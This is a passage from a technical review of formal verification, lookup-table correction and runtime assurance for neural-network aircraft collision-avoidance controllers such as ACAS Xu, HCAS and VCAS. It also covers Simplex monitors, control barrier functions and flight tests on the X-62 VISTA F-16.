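Their method adds a rounding step before each decision. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed, and 1.5 degrees for heading. All states that round to the same values give the network the same input and therefore produce the same advisory. The software can find that advisory by running the network once, so it doesn't need a verifier, and the method works for networks of any size or type.

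The search begins with every way an encounter could end in an NMAC. Only relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran placed the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, and divided the remaining possibilities into partitions:

| Quantity | Number of parts |
| --- | --- |
| Ownship position within 500 feet of the intruder | 4 |
| Ownship speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second | 11 |
| Intruder speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second | 12 |
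| Ownship heading, in steps of 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| Same altitude throughout, or losing vertical separation over time | 2 |

This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions. The software processes each one as follows:

1. It takes the advisory that the ownship was following during the last second and calculates exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
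2. It lists all the rounded states that overlap with those earlier positions.
3. For each of these states, it runs the five networks that could have been in use, one for each possible earlier advisory. It keeps the state only if a network's output matches the advisory the ownship followed.
4. It repeats the process from the states it kept.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that partition. If the aircraft in a remaining state are more than 60,760 feet apart, they are outside the system's range, where encounters begin, so the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

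Such a path shows only that the controller with rounding fails, so Bak and Tran reran the same encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft missed each other, they halved one of the rounding steps and repeated the search. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds an NMAC with the original networks.

It usually found one within a minute. In one example, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approached an ownship flying at 140. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the two aircraft came within 310 feet of each other.

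In a more worrying case, a tail chase, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100. Based on the published starting state, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. But when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, the network advised a right turn. It kept the ownship turning for most of the next minute, through almost 90 degrees, which brought it within 254 feet of the intruder and caused an NMAC.

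In another encounter, the likely cause was how the network receives the intruder's bearing. An intruder directly behind the ownship can have a bearing of either 180 or −180 degrees, so a tiny movement can shift this input from one end of its range to the other. When this happened, the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right", and an NMAC followed. The HCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer verified use x and y coordinates for the intruder's position, which do not jump this way.

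Many of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They halved the rounding steps for position and speed, which gave 3.7 million partitions, and proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. They found an NMAC with the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

The proof has limited practical use. It covers only a controller with the rounding step installed, and 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The once-a-second checks could also miss an NMAC, because at these speeds two aircraft can approach each other at more than 2,000 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot-wide NMAC zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets, a standard technique, could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

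At the speeds used in the HCAS proof, their method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in about a minute. That is roughly 2 hours of processor time on their 128-processor server, compared with 227 hours for the HCAS proof.

### How random simulation compares

Bak and Tran also tested the original networks under the same favourable assumptions, simulating 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of the two altitude cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 NMACs on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft lost vertical separation over time, the average was only 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters.

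If the expected number of NMACs in a batch of 1.5 million encounters is 0.07, the probability of finding none is e^(−0.07), or about 93 percent, so an engineer who ran only one batch would usually find nothing wrong. Julian and colleagues had used the same number of encounters in their first test of a compressed network, though with sensor noise and more realistic traffic.

The simulated failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In the same-altitude failures, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but its figures are clear. Across the 150 million same-altitude runs, every NMAC had an ownship at 452 feet per second or slower and an intruder at 927 or faster. None of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' ten properties covers that combination of speeds, which helps explain why all ten could hold for networks that fail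 elsewhere. The backward search also found same-altitude failures well outside those speed ranges, including one with an ownship at 882 feet per second and another with an intruder at 390.

These rates do not measure risk in flight, because the simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole range instead of from real traffic. Few real encounters pair an aircraft flying at 80 knots with one at 590. The networks are also compressed copies of an early research prototype, so their failures are not evidence that a certified version of ACAS Xu would fail the same way. Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same encounters, so it is unclear which failures came from the compression and which from the table. The simulations do show that these networks can cause an NMAC even with perfect sensors and compliance.

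### Pilot delay and sensor error

Julian and Kochenderfer's VCAS proof failed when they allowed pilots to respond up to three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder, and the network now advises a climb. If the pilot only then starts the descent, the aircraft cross again, and this can continue until they lose horizontal separation. The team could prove the system safe despite the delay after adding a rule that blocks a second reversal.

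When Julian and Kochenderfer added sensor error to HCAS, letting the measured position be wrong by up to 5 percent of the range, ReluVal took about 100 times longer and the proof failed. Many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer expected heavier penalties for reversals, or a limit on their number, to fix this.

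More recent work assumes worst-case sensor errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) combines the sensors, the controller and the vehicle into a single system whose only inputs are measurement errors and outside disturbances. For each starting state, the method computes how close the worst possible sequence of these inputs could bring the vehicle to failure. If the resulting margin is positive, the state is safe. For a neural network, a verifier can find the range of outputs that the errors could cause, and the analysis then assumes the worst output in that range. This keeps the guarantee valid but may reject some safe controllers. Lin and colleagues tested the method on a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera and on a rover, but not on encounters between aircraft.

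Another option is to calculate the probability that an encounter ends safely, instead of requiring safety in every case. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for VCAS networks, using a model in which the aircraft accelerate at random. This kind of guarantee can account for rare, extreme manoeuvres without treating them as certain, but it depends on the model's probabilities being right.

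### Intruders that turn

No avoidance system can be safe against every possible intruder, because a faster aircraft that keeps turning towards the ownship can eventually hit it. A proof therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder may do. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) bases its proof on hybrid games, which model two players making their own choices as the system moves.

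Encounters are much more dangerous for the ACAS Xu networks when the intruder turns at a constant rate, even if it isn't chasing the ownship. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) ran a million random same-altitude encounters for each type of intruder. Straight-flying intruders produced 8 NMACs, while turning ones produced between 411 and 599, depending on the direction and rate of turn.

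Sheikhi and Bak proposed these encounters as challenges for verification tools. Their harder variants add position errors of 100 feet, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and turns that are slightly too fast or too slow. They judged that the tools available in 2023 could not verify the networks over the full range of speeds and headings, even for straight-flying intruders. Bak and Tran had analysed that range, but only by adding the rounding step.

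Closed-loop tools have since improved, but their developers mostly test them on other problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends branch and bound, the method behind the leading single-decision verifiers, to whole control loops. Its test problems include a car's cruise control and a cart with a rotating weight. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for closed-loop tools, which tested four tools on 12 problems that had not changed since 2025. One is a VCAS encounter, but its intruder flies straight and level.

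### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learned controller against an intruder that tries to hit the ownship, the aircraft being controlled. In their simplified game, two aircraft fly towards each other at equal speed and can only accelerate up or down. The ownship can accelerate by up to 0.2 units and the intruder by up to 0.15, so the ownship has a chance to escape.

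The team divided the game's states into 23.2 million cells and looked for the critical ones, where the ownship can still escape but only if it acts correctly at once. In the other cells, either every action is safe for the moment or no action guarantees escape. The team found 185,000 critical cells, less than 1 percent of the total. If the controller acts correctly in all of them, it avoids every collision in encounters that start from a safe state.

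The team could prove the controller safe in only 21,400 critical cells, about 12 percent of them, and found counterexamples in over 90 percent of the rest. Only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cell, so about nine-tenths of random simulation runs would never test the decisions on which safety depends.

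## Storing the network's errors in a lookup table

Engineers who compress a logic table into a neural network already have the table's answer for every stored state. They can therefore find all the states where the network disagrees with the table and keep the right answers in a small store beside the network. Researchers call this combination a Safety Net. Engineers build the store once, before the system enters service, and the aircraft consults it every second:

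```
BUILD
  train network N on table T
  S = empty store
  for every grid state s in T:
      if best advisory of N at s differs from that of T:
          S[s] = best advisory of T at s

RUN, once a second
  s = grid state nearest to the measured state
  if s is in S:  issue S[s]
  otherwise:     issue the best advisory of N at s
```

The toy controller from the first section gives no advisory when the intruder is 700 feet above. If a reference table listed "descend" there and agreed with the controller at every other height, the store would hold one entry. A network with more errors needs a larger store, but the combined system still matches the table in every grid state.

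### Checking boxes of continuous inputs

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built the first Safety Net, for horizontal advisories, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Their check also covered the space between the table's points. They divided the inputs into boxes with table points at the corners. A box passed if every advisory the network could give inside it was one the table gave at a corner. For example, if the table gives "clear of conflict" at some corners and "weak left" at the others, the network may give either one anywhere in the box, but no other advisory. They checked each box first with the verifier DeepPoly, then used the slower solvers Reluplex and Planet for boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. Boxes that failed went into the store.

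To limit the work, the team fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes. The two selected network designs agreed with the table 95.4 and 95.8 percent of the time.

Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, let both speeds vary. The table has 12 values for each speed, which make 11 intervals, so the number of boxes grew by a factor of 121, to about 36.8 million. Checking the benchmark ACAS Xu networks had taken five days with fixed speeds and would have taken more than a year with varying speeds. Checking a type of network that limits how fast its outputs can change took three days, and 92.9 percent of its boxes passed. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed inputs, raised that share to 93.4 percent, but the check took 29 days.

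Even then, 2.4 million boxes failed. Storing the lower and upper limits of each box's five inputs, at four bytes per number, would take about 97 MB, not counting the advisories. Julian and colleagues had estimated that older avionics could hold about 120 MB.

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed an assurance case (a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence) for the design. Its central step treats the table as the specification, so if the combined system always agrees with the table, it meets the specification in every case. The assurance case follows a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, and Gabreau and colleagues warn that parts of the argument may have to change once the standard is final.

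### Checking every grid state

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) stored single points instead of boxes. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general format for storing only the points where a network fails. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published the first open-source Safety Nets, which use 40 networks for HCAS and 9 for VCAS. Each HCAS network covers 53,792 grid states, and each VCAS network about 4.05 million.

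The team compared three types of unit, four depths, five widths and two output formats, with five training runs for each combination, for a total of 600 runs per network. It trained and tested each network on the same complete set of grid states, which the network was meant to memorise. Separate test data is normally needed because a network can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones, but a complete set leaves no new examples to test.

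Earlier networks learned the score of every advisory. When the DLR networks instead learned to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest, the typical store for a small network shrank by at least a factor of ten. ReLUs also did better than LeakyReLU and GELU, probably because they suit the sharp borders between advisories.

| System | States the networks get right | Total size | Size of networks | Size of store |
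| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCAS | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

These percentages correspond to about 7,500 stored states for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. They seem inconsistent with the rest of the study, where the typical VCAS network needed to store a far smaller share of its states than the typical HCAS network. A few poor VCAS networks could explain the difference, because the table reports averages while the sweep reports medians.

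On a workstation processor, an HCAS lookup took an average of 20 microseconds and a VCAS lookup took 46. The system has to issue an advisory once a second. Aircraft computers are slower, but even at 1/300 of the speed, a VCAS lookup would take only about 14 milliseconds.

### Is the network needed?

Christensen and colleagues describe the HCAS result as a reduction in storage of almost three orders of magnitude, and the VCAS result as a reduction of slightly more than one. Both comparisons are with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, a much larger system that stores a score for every advisory. The new Safety Nets store no scores and cover a smaller grid.

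A plain list of the best advisory in each grid state would be a fairer comparison. Each entry needs only one byte, because its position in the list identifies the state. HCAS has 2.15 million grid states across its 40 networks, so its list would take 2.1 MiB. VCAS has 36.5 million, so its list would take 35 MiB. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding Safety Net and give exactly the same advisories without a network.

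The VCAS store is large mainly because its search structure uses about 280 bytes per entry. The DLR team estimates that a compact format with 17 bytes per entry would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the current list, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the list to 17 MiB.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, achieved much stronger compression without a network. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of a state. If two branches would continue identically, the diagram keeps a single copy of the continuation. This works well for collision avoidance because large neighbouring regions share the same advisory. Reordering the questions also removed 46 percent of the nodes in one diagram.

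The team compressed five ACAS Xu tables of 944 MB each into diagrams of 1.8 to 2.8 MB, about 12 MB in total. It then checked the generated code against every table entry. On the slowest of four small computers, a lookup took an average of 7 microseconds with a diagram and 514 microseconds with the benchmark neural networks.

Boniol and colleagues also found that average agreement can hide a network's errors. When they compared five of the benchmark networks with their tables, the networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of the states where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it advised a turn. Some of this mismatch probably comes from a difference between tables, since those in this study have about 450 million states and the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million.

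### The argument for certification

Under European guidance, developers should provide a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to build it. Statistical theory can supply such limits, but they are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net has a bound of zero, because the check covers every state on the grid, leaving no new ones, and the lookup table corrects every error the check finds.

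The guidance also calls for requirements-based verification, checking a model against each of its written requirements. The Safety Net's main requirement is to give the table's advisory in every grid state, and the check tests all of them. The DLR team argues that the same check provides evidence of stability, robustness and complete test coverage. The team treats inputs outside the permitted ranges separately, because a simple range check can detect them.

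This argument is stronger than one based on a test sample, as long as engineers check the version that will fly, because rounding can differ between computers. Repeating the check for the whole VCAS grid takes about half an hour, at 46 microseconds per state.

Christensen and colleagues did the mapping to the guidance themselves, using the 2024 edition. A draft successor from June 2026 splits the objective for generalisation bounds into one part for before training and another for after. In their reading, the zero bound meets only the part for after training.

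### Between the grid points

In flight, measurements rarely fall on the grid, so the DLR system rounds them to the nearest grid state. HCAS has a grid value every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, a 4.5-degree change shifts the assumed position sideways by about 3,100 feet, six times the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision.

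Rounding can also give a different advisory from interpolation, which blends the scores of neighbouring grid points. Suppose an intruder is 130 feet below the ownship, and the table has these invented scores, where higher is better:

| Intruder | Climb | No advisory | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ft below (grid) | 10 | 6 | Climb |
| 150 ft below (grid) | 4 | 5 | No advisory |
| 130 ft below (interpolated) | 6.4 | 5.4 | Climb |

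For an intruder 130 feet below, interpolation gives "climb", but rounding to the grid value of 150 feet gives no advisory. The Safety Net is still "100 percent correct" by its own definition, which covers only grid values.

The DLR team says that the original tables interpolate and leaves continuous coverage to future work. But for the horizontal table, Julian and colleagues also used the nearest grid point, so the difference matters mainly for vertical advisories. An advantage of rounding is that it leaves a finite number of inputs. Bak and Tran's backward search relies on this, so the search could suit a Safety Net.

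The missing scores are a bigger limitation, because ACAS X uses them to handle sensor uncertainty and several intruders. In the earlier example with two possible states, the averaged scores favoured an alert, although waiting was better in the more likely state. A Safety Net that stores only the best advisory for each state cannot compute that average. The decision diagrams have the same limitation, and Boniol and colleagues say they cannot directly handle encounters with several intruders. Damour and colleagues' networks output scores, but the box check covers only the advisory with the best score.

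### Errors in the table

A Safety Net also copies the table's mistakes, such as the unsafe "do not climb" advisory that Jeannin and colleagues found in a development version of ACAS X. If the network gave a better advisory in such a state, the check would count it as an error and store the table's advisory instead.

Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to test the ten Reluplex properties on the ACAS Xu tables, and reported that four of them failed for at least one table. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the team must have tested different versions of them. The failures of properties 5 and 7 are easier to interpret:

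- Property 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. It fails in the tables used after "weak right" and "strong right".
- Property 7 rules out strong turns when the vertical separation is large. It fails in the tables used after "weak left" and "weak right".

The team confirmed that each counterexample also occurs in the original tables. The tables may be wrong in these states, or the two properties may be too strict, since Katz, Barrett and colleagues had tested each property on only one network. Checking a network's agreement with the table cannot settle this, so evidence that the table is safe has to come from other sources, such as simulated encounters or closed-loop proofs.

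### Scaling up to the full standards

HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the standardised systems. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. VCAS covers vertical rates up to 6,000 feet per minute and has nine advisories, while ACAS Xa covers rates up to 10,000 feet per minute and has about 14.

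Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid over the full ranges would have 1.2 billion states for each ACAS Xu network, about 22,000 times as many as for HCAS. For ACAS Xa, it would have 130 million, about 32 times as many as for VCAS. If 40 ACAS Xu networks still made errors in 0.35 percent of their states, the store would need 168 million entries. At 21 bytes each, the entries would take up about 3.5 GB, nearly as much as the table the Safety Net was meant to replace.

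The tables that Boniol and colleagues compressed use a coarser grid. At the same error rate, the lookup table of errors for their 450 million states would need only about 1.6 million entries, or 33 MB. That would fit in current avionics, though networks would probably make more errors on the full logic than on HCAS. The decision diagrams already represent the same tables exactly in about 12 MB.

### Controllers without a reference table

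A Safety Net needs the right answer for every input, so the method does not work for a controller trained by reinforcement learning if there is no reference table. Genin and colleagues' simplified game is an exception, because they had calculated which actions still allowed an escape in each cell. A lookup table could hold one of those actions for every cell where the controller might fail. But that calculation already solves the problem the controller was trained for, and it becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

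According to EASA, the draft European guidance extends to reinforcement learning. Developers of such controllers can't use a Safety Net to claim a generalisation bound of zero unless they have a complete reference. Without one, they need other evidence, such as proofs of specific properties or a trusted monitor that can override the controller in flight.

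## Runtime monitors and backup controllers on aircraft

A controller that engineers cannot fully verify may still be acceptable if a trusted component takes over before the controller causes harm. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems. It has four parts:

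- The complex controller performs well, but nobody has shown that it is always safe.
- The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified it.
- The monitor watches the aircraft's state and often the complex controller's output as well.
- The switch passes on the output of whichever controller the monitor selects.

The backup can do much less than the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a learned controller might steer a drone efficiently through traffic, while its backup can only turn round and hold altitude.

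The monitor can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. If it does so too early, the complex controller may cause the same problem again, and control will switch rapidly between it and the backup controller. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away.

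### Switching in time

The architecture is sound only if the monitor switches while the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The switching distance therefore has to cover everything that happens before the backup manoeuvre is complete:

switching distance ≥ 500 ft + closing speed × (detection delay + response delay + manoeuvre time)

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 400 feet per second, so they close at 800 feet per second. The intruder stays level. The ownship's backup is an automatic climb, in which it accelerates upwards at 0.25 g until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The ownship takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet in that time. It needs about 5.6 seconds in total to gain the 100 feet that prevent a near mid-air collision.

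If the monitor checks once a second, it may detect the danger a second late, which brings the total to 6.6 seconds. The aircraft close by 5,280 feet in that time, so the monitor has to switch when they are at least 5,780 feet apart. If it switches at 4,000 feet, the ownship has climbed only about 70 feet when the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet, even though the backup has worked perfectly.

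The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If a pilot flies the backup manoeuvre and takes five seconds to respond, the distance grows to 9,780 feet. If the climb is automatic but the intruder might be climbing at 10 feet per second, it is about 8,700 feet. Some monitors recalculate the limit during flight using real-time reachability, a fast version of the reachable-set analysis that engineers use for closed-loop proofs.

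### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the controller's whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, which assigns a number h(x) to each state x. The number is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

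dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

The filter chooses its action u by solving a small quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

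minimise (u − u_c)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_c is the action the complex controller wants. If it already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

A descent towards an altitude floor shows the one-dimensional case. Let d be the remaining height above the floor and v the speed of descent. With h = d, dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. The approach speed may not exceed α times the remaining distance. Suppose α is 0.1 per second and the controller keeps asking for a descent of 80 feet per second:

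| Height above floor | Fastest permitted descent | Filter's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 80 ft/s |
| 800 ft | 80 ft/s | 80 ft/s |
| 400 ft | 40 ft/s | 40 ft/s |
| 100 ft | 10 ft/s | 10 ft/s |

The filter has no effect above 800 feet. Below that, the aircraft descends ever more slowly and never reaches the floor.

A larger α lets the filter wait longer but requires a harder pull-up. When the filter first acts, the aircraft has to slow its descent by αv each second, which is 8 feet per second squared, or about 0.25 g. With α at 0.3, the filter waits until 267 feet, and the aircraft then needs about 0.75 g. If the aircraft can manage only 0.25 g, no available action meets the condition and the guarantee fails. A function h is a valid control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an available action that meets the condition, just as a runtime monitor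 works only if it switches to the backup controller while that controller can still keep the aircraft safe.

For collision avoidance between aircraft, h could be the distance to the intruder minus a minimum separation. The intruder's motion also changes h, so the guarantee depends on assumed limits to that motion. Robots in one fleet can apply the condition to each other more easily because they can share the work of avoidance.

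### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to run experimental flight software. They completed 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the filter's limits, although an AI pilot can also fly the VISTA. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.

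Guardrails computes its barrier function h by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. If the aircraft can complete the turn, h is the smallest margin to any limit during it. While h is positive, the aircraft can still make the turn safely.

A quadratic program would also need to know how h responds to a small change in each state variable, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft. Guardrails avoids this by blending two commands:

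command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh) when h ≥ 0

The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. Suppose β is 1, the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary, and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. When h is 1, λ is 0.37, and the aircraft receives a command to roll towards the boundary at about 22 degrees per second. When h reaches zero, it receives only the backup's command.

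| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed within both limits |
| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
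| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break them for 10 minutes | Position and altitude limits held, with slight load overshoots |

The overshoots happened because Guardrails limited the commanded load and used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger filter would reduce the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot more control. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor.

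The team counts all 14 test points as successes. These results show that the method can work on a real aircraft with an uncooperative pilot, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the tests had been random samples of normal use, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent. The tests also used fixed limits, and the team leaves avoiding other aircraft to future work.

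### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a simpler form of runtime assurance on its F-16s since 2014. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the human pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it but does not have to do anything, so it can still work when a hard manoeuvre has made the pilot lose consciousness.

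Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a higher total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its undated page *Auto GCAS*. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of such accidents. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Engineers are still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

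Auto GCAS is a strong precedent for letting software take the controls from a pilot at the last moment. It is weaker evidence about collisions between aircraft, because terrain does not move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The published totals also count only saves, not crashes the system failed to prevent or recoveries that were unnecessary.

### The ASTM practice for complex functions

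ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021), covers runtime assurance for functions that are hard to certify in the usual way, and uses ground collision avoidance as an example. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before a flight that the function itself works as required.

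Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the approach from within the group that drafted this edition. It has several main conditions:

- The monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If the job calls for level A, the strictest level, so do these parts.
- At every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour, and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or rule out operation there.
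- The switching threshold has to reflect what the backup can still recover from, including delays.
- The trusted parts may not use unverified data directly. An input manager has to check the data for consistency first.

The practice leaves the design of the monitor and backup to the developer. One of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot with an automatic backup and a human pilot as a second backup.

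The main commercial attraction is that developers could retrain a network after approval with little new certification work, because the safety argument depends on the other parts. ASTM wrote the practice with uncrewed aircraft in mind but says it may also apply to crewed ones. Aviation authorities still decide how much credit to give a monitor in each approval.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

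Some monitors check whether a network is operating outside the conditions it was trained for, rather than whether the aircraft is in danger. For a collision avoidance network with five numeric inputs, this can be a simple range check, as in a Safety Net. Camera images have too many values for a range check, so the recent tests described here all concern vision systems.

A network's own confidence is a poor guide in unfamiliar conditions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a network can be highly confident but badly wrong on images unlike its training data.

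Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a monitor on a drone that used a neural network to look for people on its landing site, with dummies in place of people. The network's operational design domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts up to 10 degrees. The monitor also compared each image's brightness, saturation, complexity and number of edges with those of the training images.

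Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such checks detect errors. Their runway-detection network made errors in 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. Another checked the same four image properties as the drone's monitor. A third compared the network's internal signals with those from correct detections during training. The percentages below are calculated from the published shares of all images.

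| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Signals inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected 20 percent of images at random would also catch about 20 percent of the errors. The position and image monitors did hardly better than chance, and only the internal signals gave a clear benefit. All three together still missed more than half of the errors.

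The image monitor was better at noticing that conditions had changed. When Dario and colleagues put the images moderately or badly out of focus, it rejected all of them, but it rejected only 19 percent of images with a medium level of frosted blur. The network can still get unusual images right, however. In medium fog, the monitor caught 76 percent of the errors but also rejected 79 percent of the correct results. The team concludes that such monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

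*TRIM* (2026) shows a similar trade-off for networks that locate objects in three dimensions. Its best monitor had a false alarm rate of 24 percent when it detected half of the errors. The rate rose to 50 percent at 80 percent detection, 64 percent at 90 percent and 76 percent at 95 percent. An aircraft could not operate usefully if it switched to its backup controller that often.

### Needless interventions and shared sensors

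Even a low false alarm rate can cause trouble because monitors run continuously. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 will interrupt a flight about every 2.8 hours. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Its designers met this requirement by making the system wait until the last instant to act, which leaves a smaller margin for errors in the map, the measured position or the predicted path.

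Waiting does not help a monitor that cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. Combining several camera frames might help, but in one comparison in *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one cut the false alarm rate only from 83 to 77 percent at a 95 percent detection rate. The objection is therefore much stronger against monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs than against monitors that check physical limits.

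Shared sensors cause the opposite problem, a missed alarm. If the controller and the monitor use the same tracker and it fails to detect an intruder, neither will react. Suppose they have separate sensors that each miss one intruder in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same intruder only once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as a faulty transponder on the intruder, both sensors miss it about once in 10,000 encounters.

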